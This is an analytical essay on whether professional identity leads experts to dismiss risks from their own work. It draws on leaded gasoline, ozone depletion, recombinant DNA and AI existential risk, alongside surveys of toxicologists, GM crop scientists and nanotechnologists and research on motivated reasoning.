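# Professional identity and expert dismissal of technology risks: leaded gasoline, ozone depletion, recombinant DNA and AI

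## What counts as experts dismissing a risk from their own work?

People who develop a technology tend to understand it best, so they are often the first who could notice that it might do harm. Yet chemists and engineers defended lead in gasoline for decades while it poisoned people, whereas molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 over a danger that later looked small. The usual explanation for such differences is money. A less studied one is *professional identity*, a person's sense of who they are and what they are worth as a member of an occupation or discipline. A chemist who has devoted a career to a compound has a personal stake in its safety, even without owning shares in the company that sells it.

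The suspicion that experts dismiss risks from their own work dates back to at least 1925. On 20 May that year, the US Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive that stops engines from knocking. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, saying there were "two diametrically opposed conceptions" in the room. He said chemists and engineers in industry took it for granted that a little thing like industrial poisoning should not hold up industrial progress, while the "sanitary experts", who worked in public health, took it for granted that health came first.

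The other side did not accept the description. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who had tested leaded gasoline on animals, replied that medical men with the public's interests at heart had been handling the hazards for months. Speaking for the company as well as himself, he said "our attitude" was that the material should be treated "solely on the basis of facts". A Doctor Hammer, speaking for the chemists, said some speakers did not appreciate how seriously chemists as a whole took the matter. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an apparent "gift of God" and asked to be guided by "not fears but facts".

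Henderson's division was also too simple. Francis Patterson was a sanitary expert by any definition, having spent 18 years as an industrial physician and then as head of industrial hygiene for Pennsylvania. Yet he thought the additive was just one more lead trade among hundreds. Henderson's chemist colleagues at Yale told him that lead was far from the only substance that could stop engine knock.

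Henderson blamed the split between the two sides on a professional outlook. But some of the people he was describing also worked for the manufacturers, and they had trained in a different profession from his. Hubert Work, the Secretary of the Interior, had admitted that morning, before any of the experts spoke, that "None of us knows much about it as yet".

### Identity and the things people confuse it with

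Much of the research on professional identity concerns doctors and nurses, and it has not settled on a definition. In *Definitions of professional identity formation*, Schumm, Kremling and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 articles on how people in medicine acquire such an identity and found no definition in four of them. The definitions they found mostly concerned values and norms, and the recurring phrase for the end result was to "think, act, and feel like a physician". A nurse interviewed for *Factors influencing the development of nursing professionalism* put it more simply: "It's not just a job to make a living." Applying the idea to chemists or AI researchers seems reasonable, but it goes beyond what these studies examined.

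The nurse's remark separates identity from *financial interest*, meaning pay, funding or profit that depends on a technology's continued use. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, propose three rules of thumb for separating conflicts of interest, such as company money, from the interests that come with being a scientist. The first is whether the interest can be removed, since an investigator can sell shares but can't undo their training in a discipline. The second is how far its influence extends. A sponsor can influence a whole body of research, while one scientist's convictions affect only that scientist's work. The third is whether the direction of the bias is known. Company money favours the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants glory can find it on either side of a question.

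Professional identity explains very little about history if pride in the profession can lead one scientist to dismiss a danger and another to announce it, because it then fits every outcome. It becomes a useful explanation only when someone says in advance which scientists it should lead to dismiss a danger and which to announce it.

Bero and Grundy are in the minority who refuse to call non-financial interests conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that 198 of 206 articles favoured treating them as conflicts. In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, went further. Ruling on a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco, he thought the company's well-paid witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy present the ruling as a warning, because there is strong evidence that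 sponsorship distorts results. There is less evidence about other interests, partly because, as *Understanding “interests”* points out, researchers have studied them less.

*Disciplinary training* is harder to separate from identity, since the same years of education produce both. In 1925, Henderson calculated that a man in heavy New York traffic might inhale about half a milligram of lead in a ten-hour day. He remarked that a chemist would consider this exceedingly small, but a specialist in industrial disease would consider it serious. Training can explain this difference without any appeal to self-worth, because the chemist has learned to judge quantities by their effect in a flask and the specialist by their effect in a body that stores lead for years.

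Other cases are *honest disagreement over thin evidence*. Kehoe reported as much lead in the excreta of people with no known exposure as in those of experimenters who handled the additive. Joseph Aub of Harvard said that normal people had none. They disagreed partly about laboratory technique and had poor tools for settling the question. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the means to measure suitably small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Even with better tools, the two sides of a dispute may rely on different evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, which traced citations in a long dispute over low-fat diets and heart disease, found that the two sides differed more in which studies they used than in how they interpreted the same studies.

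The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* usefully distinguishes vested interests from "intellectual resistance" among scientists, but it uses the second label for both attachment to familiar paradigms and waiting for very strong evidence. Experts who demand very strong evidence for every claim, welcome or unwelcome, are being strict, and there is reason to suspect the influence of professional identity only when they demand it just for claims that would embarrass their profession.

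### Dismissal, burden of proof, consensus shift

*Dismissal* means treating a proposed hazard as not worth investigating or acting on. Experts who investigate a hazard and find it small have not dismissed it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and went ahead. How much risk they should have accepted is debatable, but they did not dismiss it. Patterson came much closer to dismissal in 1925, when he supposed, without offering measurements, that street flushing would carry the lead from exhaust into the rivers around Manhattan, where it would make "a very suitable deposit".

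The definition applies to claims more easily than to people. Patterson dismissed the risk from street dust, but he also seconded the motion for an expert committee to study the hazard. Kehoe had run experiments, so on the strict definition he was not dismissing anything, even though his untreated guinea pigs had absorbed lead from a contaminated room, which made the comparison useless. There is also a grey area, because someone can commission studies indefinitely to avoid acting, and in the early years outsiders would find this hard to tell from diligence.

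The *burden of proof* determines which side must produce evidence and what happens in the meantime. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial poisons, held that leaded gasoline should stay out of general use until there was adequate information that it was safe, while Howard held that its development should continue until somebody proved the harm. They could have disagreed about this even if they had agreed on every fact then known.

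A *consensus shift* is a lasting change, towards danger or towards safety, in the position of most relevant experts and their official assessments. The relaxation of the rules on recombinant DNA in the decades after 1975 is an example of a shift towards safety. Such shifts are hard to date. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* lists the usual faults of surveys of scientists, including low response rates and a lack of repeat surveys, and for the older cases there may be no survey. Official reports and regulations then have to stand in for expert opinion, and they probably lag behind it.

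### The four main cases

Engineers and chemists at General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and du Pont developed leaded gasoline. Kovarik names these companies as its principal developers in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. Its critics, mostly physicians and physiologists, correctly expected exhaust to poison the public slowly. Hanson and Bridbord, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* that the agency began to act against lead in gasoline in 1972 and that legal challenges to its rules ran until 1976. Every country has since removed lead from car fuel, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes the use of lead in gasoline as "a catastrophe for global health".

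Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable compounds that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans. The experts in this case were either upstream scientists, who develop a technology, or downstream scientists, who study its effects on health or the environment. Downstream scientists, mostly atmospheric chemists, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, but notes that people may have missed earlier clues. Mazur reports in *True Warnings and False Alarms* that there is now broad agreement that the chemists were right.

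Recombinant DNA does not fit the pattern of experts denying a risk, because the people who feared it were the molecular biologists using it. The technique joins genetic material from different organisms, and they worried that it might create new pathogens. Paul Berg postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues objected. In 1974 a committee he led asked for a moratorium on some kinds of work, and other biologists observed it. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with guidelines. The feared epidemics never came. Berg said in 2007 that the group had "overestimated the risks", though he still thought caution had been sensible given how little anyone knew at the time.

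Artificial intelligence is the unresolved case. The proposed harm is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In 1951, Alan Turing already expected machines to take control at some stage. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, they noted that some people ignored such concerns or considered them science fiction. By November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, described the question as part of mainstream scientific and policy debate. Experts still disagree, and the individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Because opinion is still changing and nobody knows where it will settle, nobody can yet tell which AI researchers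 dismissed a real danger and which were right to reject a false one.

### Famous errors and forgotten good calls

The leaded gasoline and ozone cases are famous because the hazards were real. When experts dismiss a worry that comes to nothing, there is usually no scandal and no book. A list of notorious errors therefore cannot show how often experts are wrong about risks from their own work, and it is a poor guide to why they are wrong.

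*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how studying only cases with the same outcome can mislead. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all had fast growth and tightly controlled labour, and concluded that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Geddes added the slow-growing countries, many of which controlled labour just as tightly, and the relationship disappeared. Across the developing world, labour control accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and tighter control went with slightly slower growth. The same problem arises if we study only experts who were wrong. Even if all of them were proud of their profession and impatient with outsiders, we couldn't conclude that these traits explain their error without checking the experts who were right, who may have been just as proud.

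Researchers who study missed hazards are aware of this problem in their literature. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that every case in the European Environment Agency's first volume of "late lessons" was a missed hazard. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms. Only four met their definition of a false alarm. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still too uncertain to say.

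The count of four false alarms out of 88 reflects badly on experts who dismiss risks, largely because it includes a false alarm only if a government regulated the supposed hazard. The claimed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism is excluded because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They were right to do so, as a series of large studies found no association. A count built this way will miss a good share of the cases in which expert scepticism was both correct and effective.

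Mazur started from a better list, Edward Lawless's catalogue of public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, and checked decades later how 31 of them had turned out. By the count in Resources' review of *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, which is much closer to an even split. But the list covers only alarms that grew into public controversies, and the count rates the warnings rather than insiders' opinions of them. It leaves out the worries that specialists dismissed in private, rightly or wrongly. Three smaller cases (prenatal X-rays, particle colliders, and "mirror" bacteria built from reversed molecules) widen the comparison here, but seven hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate.

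### What would show that identity mattered

The most convincing evidence would be different judgements from experts who have the same data and the same pay but different professional standing. For example, two university chemists might read the same measurements, neither with any company money, but one of them made a reputation with the compound in question. If that chemist sees less danger, professional identity is a possible explanation. One pair would prove little, since any two people can differ, but the same difference across many pairs would be hard to explain by chance.

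Clean tests of whether professional identity leads experts to dismiss a risk are rare. The next best test is probably a change within one person, such as a scientist who gives up consulting fees but keeps defending the product, or one who leaves the field and starts to worry although the evidence has stayed the same. Even then, other explanations have to be ruled out. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* points to familiarity. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed complacency among executives, engineers and government overseers, who do not share a profession. The same article notes that white men worry less about environmental health risks than other people do, and most scientists have been white men.

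By this standard, the 1925 exchange between Kehoe and Henderson settles very little. They differed in their ties to the manufacturer, in what they had measured, and in which professional group they spoke for, and any of these could explain their disagreement. Patterson's case is more useful because he had the background of one side but reached the conclusion of the other. That counts against training as the full explanation, but the role of professional identity still needs to be tested.

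## Do people who develop a technology rate its risks lower than other experts do?

People who develop a technology usually rate its risks lower than other experts do, though the difference is often modest and has several possible causes. Researchers have surveyed experts on nuclear waste, chemicals, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. In each field, some groups saw less danger than others, and these were usually the groups closer to making or selling the technology.

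These surveys make two comparisons that are easy to confuse. An *affiliation effect* is a difference in risk judgements between experts in the same discipline who work for different kinds of employer, such as toxicologists at a chemical company and at a university. A *disciplinary effect* is a difference between experts trained in different fields, such as ecologists and molecular biologists. Financial interest is the obvious explanation for differences between employers, but a much weaker one for disagreements between two groups who both work at universities on public money.

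In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) found that perceptions of risk varied with both field and employer among 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

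Federal scientists had no shareholders, yet they were on the same side as the consultants, so profit can't fully explain the affiliation effect. The disciplinary effect partly reflects values. Life scientists objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, and someone can hold that view while agreeing with the engineers about how likely a leak is. Also, not all the physicists and chemists had helped develop nuclear technology.

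### Industry toxicologists and animal tests

Surveys of toxicologists are better for studying how employers affect experts' views of risk, because everyone surveyed has the same profession. Toxicologists rely heavily on animal tests to find out what a chemical might do to people, and they disagree about how much these tests show.

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared the views of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with those of 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Respondents said whether they agreed that evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Among the toxicologists, 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees. These percentages come from *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, which lists them alongside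 its own results from Canada.

In a shorter article on the US survey, also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that the industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests predict effects on human health, but less confident than the others when a test pointed to cancer. The article calls the difference between employers an "affiliation bias", which goes a little too far, because a gap between two groups does not show which of them is biased.

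Slovic and Malmfors repeated the survey twice with other colleagues. In March 1993 they wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and received 150 replies. In January 1994 they wrote to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society and received 312. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) analyses the British replies. The table gives the percentage of toxicologists who agreed with each statement.

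| Country and employer | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2 | 42.1 | −26.1 |
| Canada, universities | 71.7 | 58.3 | −13.4 |
| Canada, government | 68.4 | 56.4 | −12.0 |
| Britain, industry | 51.7 | 29.7 | −22.0 |
| Britain, universities | 36.9 | 39.3 | +2.4 |
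| Britain, government | 50.0 | 35.2 | −14.8 |

In both countries, the industry toxicologists lost the most confidence when the result was cancer. On the cancer statement, the gap between industry and university toxicologists was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and chance would produce a gap of 16 points about one time in ten. But the gap was in the same direction in all three countries, which is harder to explain by chance.

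This looks like *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by different standards depending on whether its conclusion is welcome. A chemical company's toxicologists, for example, seem to trust animal tests until one shows that the company's product causes cancer in rats, a finding the company does not want.

There is also a fairly good innocent explanation. Laboratories often give animals far larger doses than people encounter, and some tumours appear only because the dose was so high. In the British survey, 85.5% of toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate the human risk for this reason. A toxicologist can therefore believe, without contradiction, that animals are a good guide to poisons in general but not to cancer. British industry toxicologists had more experience of testing than academics, so they may have been more familiar with the problem. British government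 toxicologists, who had no products to sell, also became more doubtful when the statement was about cancer.

A study could separate the explanations by showing company toxicologists the same tumours and varying who makes the chemical. If they found the result more convincing when a rival made the chemical, the high doses could not explain the difference. Neither the Canadian nor the British survey did this, but both gave toxicologists a table of results from four studies of bromoethane, labelled only "Chemical B", in male and female rats and mice. The toxicologists rated the strength of the evidence for cancer in each study. In each country, only eight people gave the same four ratings as the majority of an expert panel at the US National Toxicology Program.

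Toxicologists disagree widely even when they have identical data and no brand to defend. In Canada, those who saw stronger evidence of cancer in the table were more likely to be women and to consider nuclear power a high risk to society. Since nuclear power has no bearing on tumours in rats, some toxicologists seem more inclined than others to see danger.

The British ratings of everyday hazards suggest the same thing. Academics were over 15 points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, which could reflect company scientists protecting their products. But the gap was the same size for alcohol and suntanning, in which a drug or chemical company has little stake. Gender may explain part of the difference, since women were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of the 29 hazards and made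 up 38.1% of the academics but 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the affiliation effect was real in both countries but that they could not separate its causes.

Three decades after the US survey, Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, with separate surveys of European risk assessors and the German-speaking Swiss public. They asked about animal tests and newer methods that use cells or computer models, and found that risk assessors associated the newer methods with higher uncertainty. They compared risk assessors with the public, but did not compare company toxicologists with academic ones.

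### Ecologists and molecular biologists on GM crops

The surveys of toxicologists can't show how the effect of discipline compares with that of employer, because all the respondents shared a discipline. Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, recorded the discipline, employer and funding source of each of the 62 Scandinavian scientists they interviewed.

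They used *Q-methodology*, a technique for finding groups of people who think alike. Each scientist ranked the same 36 statements on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each point on the scale took a fixed number of statements, from one at each end to six in the middle, so the scientists had to decide what mattered most to them. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group scientists whose overall rankings were similar. They averaged the rankings within each group, giving more weight to the most typical members, to produce a single ranking that summarizes the group's outlook.

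Fifty-six of the scientists fell clearly into one of two groups. The 31 in the cautious group stressed that ecosystems are too complex to predict how GM crops will affect them. The 25 in the favourable group stressed that GM crops are useful and pose no unique risks. The groups contradicted each other on a few points, such as whether present knowledge is good enough to judge the crops' environmental safety. More often, one group felt strongly about a statement on which the other had no strong opinion, so much of their disagreement was about which questions to ask.

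All 11 scientists employed by the GM industry were in the favourable group, and all 13 ecologists were in the cautious one. Molecular biology, the discipline that produced genetic engineering along with its neighbouring fields, had members in both, and its numbers are the most informative:

| Discipline and funding | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists, public funding | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists, public funding | 7 | 7 |
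| Molecular biologists, some or all funding from the GM industry | 1 | 15 |

Funding had an effect among molecular biologists. Almost all of those with industry money were favourable, while those without it were evenly divided. But industry money cannot explain why publicly funded molecular biologists were also much more favourable than publicly funded ecologists.

Professional identity could explain the difference, since molecular biologists would be judging their own field's achievement, but so could training. Kvakkestad and colleagues describe molecular biology as a discipline that aims to control living things at the molecular level, and ecology as one that studies whole, complex systems. An ecologist might doubt predictions about GM crops for the same reason she doubts other predictions about ecosystems.

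Four of the seven publicly funded molecular biologists in the cautious group did risk research at an independent foundation, and nobody from that foundation was in the favourable group. These four had much the same training as the favourable molecular biologists but a different job, so training alone does not determine a scientist's view. The conventional plant breeders, who improve crops without genetic engineering, also divided by workplace. The two at universities were favourable, whereas the four at a conventional breeding company were cautious. Kvakkestad and colleagues suggest that this is because the university breeders had more contact with molecular biologists. The company's breeders may instead have been defending their craft against a newer rival, and six people are too few to show which explanation is right.

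The sample was small and not random. One of the statements that divided the groups most sharply was about whether to trust the industry's own research, which may have helped put all the company scientists on the same side.

### Nanotechnology's makers and testers

Nanotechnology manipulates matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The "upstream" scientists who develop it are mostly physicists, chemists and engineers, while the "downstream" scientists include toxicologists and epidemiologists.

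Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin-Madison interviewed upstream and downstream nanotechnology scientists around 2005. In *The larger world of nano*, Mody (2008) reports that none of the upstream scientists said they were particularly worried about risks, and some were adamant that activists and Luddites had invented the concern. Nearly all of them learned about the toxicity of nanomaterials from the mass media, and only one had read peer-reviewed articles on it. Their confidence may have been justified, but it was not based on knowledge of the toxicology. The downstream scientists thought there might well be new risks.

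Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, come closest to observing something like professional identity. Johansson, an anthropologist, spent a year among scientists in Sweden and another in California, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. The nanoscientists talked about their materials with affection. One compared them to babies that "you need to educate", and another called carbon nanotubes "sexy". The toxicologists watched nanoparticles kill cells. One had examined a nanoclay, an ingredient of paint and toothpaste, under an electron microscope, seen a landscape of needles, and begun wearing a mask to handle it.

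The nanoscientists and toxicologists were hard to tell apart in the laboratory because both followed the same safety protocols, but they differed when Johansson asked them to talk about risk. The timing of the interviews may explain some of this difference. He interviewed 51 of the study's 74 nanoscientists in Sweden in 2003 and 2004, when hardly anyone there discussed the dangers of nanomaterials, and all the toxicologists in California several years later.

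The best figures on the gap between developers and other experts come from *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014), which surveyed 404 experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. They included 180 scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 121 who studied the effects on health, safety and the environment, and 103 who worked for government agencies that regulate risks or do research. Of the developers, 61% thought that the benefits of nanotechnology greatly outweigh its risks, compared with 44% of the health and safety researchers and 28% of the government group. Developers were also the least likely to answer "don't know", at 11% against 23% in the government group, although judging risks was not their speciality.

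The experts also rated the risk of 14 specific uses and situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in the workplace. Developers gave the lowest ratings and the government group the highest. Their averages on a combined index differed by a little under half a standard deviation, so many developers saw more risk than the average member of the government group. All three groups ranked the 14 situations in roughly the same order.

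An expert's group explained only about 4% of the variation in the index. The gap between developers and health and safety researchers was no longer statistically significant once Beaudrie and colleagues controlled for gender, education and year of degree. Men made up 89% of the developers but only 60% of the health and safety researchers. The gap between developers and the government group lost significance once they also controlled for discipline and employer. This second result is weaker evidence against an upstream effect than it seems, because most developers had trained in the physical sciences and few regulators had. Controlling for discipline therefore removes much of what distinguishes developers from regulators.

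How an expert rated other technologies, including pesticides, nuclear power and vaccines, was a better predictor than any of these. Professional identity does not easily explain this, because nanoscientists protecting their sense of professional worth should be unusually relaxed about nanomaterials but not about pesticides. The difference between the groups almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for views of other technologies and attitudes to regulation and to the novelty of the risks. This suggests that many developers were calm about technology in general, but it does not rule out an influence of identity, because people may absorb those attitudes from their profession.

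### When scientists worry more than the public

*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, a 2007 paper by Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, found that nanoscientists, who develop the technology, were more concerned than the public about its effects on health and pollution. They were also more optimistic about its benefits, as expected. The study put identically worded questions to 363 leading US nanoscientists and 1,015 US adults. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, over 30% of the scientists thought that nanotechnology might endanger human health, compared with 20% of the public. For pollution, the figures were 20% and 15%.

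The public worried more about the other five risks in the survey. For example, 38% of the public were concerned about the loss of US jobs, compared with 6% of the scientists. But the scientists worried more than the public about their materials doing physical harm, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people defending their life's work. Scheufele's explanation was that they knew how little anyone had studied the question, and were saying "we don't know".

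This does not contradict what Beaudrie and colleagues found, because developers can worry less than toxicologists and still worry more than members of the public, most of whom had heard little about nanotechnology. It is harder to reconcile with Powell's interviews from only two years earlier, in which nobody was particularly worried. The survey covered far more scientists and may have reached more worried ones. The scientific debate about health effects had also grown in the meantime.

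Comparing experts with the public is a poor test of whether experts dismiss risks, because experts may give lower ratings based on what they know. For 36 of 38 hazards, Canadian toxicologists were less likely than the public to choose "high risk". But more than four in five of them also rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day. They were right, because the danger depends on the dose.

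### Choosing a job, knowing a subject, identifying with a field

A person who dislikes GM crops is unlikely to apply for a job at a company that makes them, and the company may be unlikely to hire someone who does. Either would produce an affiliation effect without the job changing anyone's mind. Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for both the GM companies and the independent foundation. The same goes for disciplines, since fascination with the complexity of nature may lead a student to become an ecologist. All these surveys questioned people once, after they had chosen their careers. To separate choice from influence, researchers would have to question the same people before they entered a field or took a job, and again some years later.

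Differences in knowledge are just as hard to control for. Toxicologists know more than physicists about what particles do to lungs, which may be why they worry more. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of testing products than other toxicologists, and this may explain their lower concern. Because greater knowledge can raise or lower a rating, a low rating by itself is not a sign of bias. For most of the hazards in these surveys, there was also no agreed answer to check the experts' ratings against, especially for nanomaterials, where toxicology research had hardly begun.

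The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the researchers measured professional identity. They recorded where people worked and what they had studied, but not how much their self-respect depended on their work. A direct test would be to ask scientists with the same training and funding how strongly they identify with their field, then compare how they rate its risks with how they rate unrelated ones. If identity leads experts to play down risks from their own work, those who identify more strongly should rate their own field's risks lower than their colleagues do, but rate unrelated risks no lower.

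## How could professional identity change an expert's judgement of risk?

The surveys found gaps between groups of experts but could not show what caused them. Professional identity could cause these gaps in several ways. An expert might want a reassuring conclusion, or might want to keep the respect of colleagues who have already reached one. Members of a profession might decide that outsiders are not competent to judge its work. The gaps could also arise without anyone's judgement being distorted, if people who worry less about risk choose the field, or if its training teaches them to notice some harms and not others. Each explanation leads to a different prediction, so researchers could in principle tell them apart.

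The sociologist Bernard Barber described the general problem early on in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). He complained in its subtitle that scholars had studied religious and ideological resistance to discoveries but not resistance by scientists themselves. One reason for the neglect may be that such resistance is embarrassing to scientists. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) reports Barber's point that it conflicts with open-mindedness, one of the strongest values in science.

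Campanario collected cases in which 19 future Nobel laureates met resistance from other scientists and 24 had trouble with journal editors or referees. When Thomas Cech found that RNA can act as an enzyme, enzymologists were outraged that he called this "catalysis". But every discovery in the collection later won a Nobel Prize, so, like a list of notorious errors, it leaves out the ideas that experts were right to reject.

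In *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, Martin (1978) argued that sociologists should pay more attention to two separate influences on how scientists treat unorthodox ideas: links to outside interests and vested interests in professional expertise.

### Wanting the reassuring answer

Motivated reasoning is the most general of these explanations. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion can't just decide to believe it, so they search their memories for facts and rules that support it and try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion.

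In one experiment, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study about caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine sped up the disease, and others that it slowed it. Heavy coffee drinkers were less persuaded when the study found caffeine harmful, and people who consumed little caffeine were less persuaded when it found caffeine helpful. Those who disliked the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them a little lower.

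In another experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted their view. Their criticisms were respectable, such as a small sample or a missing control. By the end the groups disagreed more than at the start, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence. But the experimenters had supplied the criticisms. Before people received any, a single study swayed supporters and opponents alike towards its conclusion. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find anything wrong with it.

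This result is worrying for experts, who can usually find something wrong with a study, but it is also hopeful because better evidence leaves less to criticize.

Kunda acknowledges that prior beliefs could also explain the results of both experiments. Coffee drinkers may have started with different beliefs about caffeine, and people who already think something is safe have a reason to suspect a study that finds it dangerous. Kunda replies that the few researchers who tried to rule out this explanation got similar results. The same ambiguity affects any comparison between a chemist and a physician, who will rarely start from the same beliefs.

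If motivated reasoning explains an expert's confidence, the expert should judge the same method differently depending on its conclusion. The bias should persist in private and after retirement, since a retired chemist can still be proud of a compound. It should weaken as the evidence becomes harder to fault.

### Keeping the respect of colleagues

People may also want a conclusion because their group holds it. In *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) proposed that people credit or dismiss dangers in ways that support their cultural identities, a kind of motivated reasoning in which the motive is to belong. They were trying to explain why white men fear various risks less than other people do. In a study of 1,800 people, they found that the effect of race and gender on perceived risk depended on cultural outlook. Their explanation is that white men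 with hierarchical and individualistic views are sceptical when someone claims that an activity central to their way of life is harmful.

The study did not measure professional identity, and a profession is not a culture in this sense. The idea also applies to chemists if they care as much about other chemists' good opinion as people do about their neighbours', which is plausible but unproven.

Kahan later made a stronger claim, that people who are better at reasoning use the skill to protect their group's beliefs. In a 2017 article, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, but at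 a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers varied whether the correct answer was that crime rose or fell. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. They did better on the handgun problem mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between political groups was widest among the most numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) calls the original article a classic.

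The claim about skill has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication, since it was designed to test a way of reducing bias. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tried again with 746 people in Western Europe, using figures about immigration policy. They found that people misread numbers in favour of their own side, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarized. The large preregistered replication, whose analysis plan was fixed in advance, also failed to reproduce the original result about numeracy.

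There is decent evidence that people read numbers in a way that favours their group, but only weak evidence that clever people do it more. The original result would suggest that the most capable scientists are the least trustworthy about their own field, but the replications give little support for that. The replications also used members of the public and political questions, so they didn't directly test how a toxicologist reads a toxicology paper.

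If experts are protecting their standing among colleagues, their judgements of risk would be expected to depend on what those colleagues think. They would resist a warning less before the profession has taken a side than afterwards. A young chemist would defend a compound the profession supports despite never having worked with it, and a retired chemist who no longer sees other chemists would gradually stop defending it. These patterns would not follow if experts were only defending their own past work.

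### Deciding who is competent to judge

Experts can also reject a warning by treating the person who gives it as unqualified. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) introduced the term *boundary-work* for scientists' efforts to distinguish their work from activities they consider unscientific. Within a profession, the term means members' efforts to define who is competent to judge a question.

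One of Gieryn's examples is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists believed they could read a person's character from the shape of the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged their leader, George Combe, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already shown contempt for phrenology and so could not be fair judges, and he told his audiences to look at nature for themselves. The anatomists won the dispute, and Combe did not get the university's chair of logic. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed phrenology into its debates.

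An accusation of incompetence may be both self-serving and correct. The anatomists had careers and authority to protect, and they were also right about phrenology. Gieryn does not think boundary-work implies bad faith.

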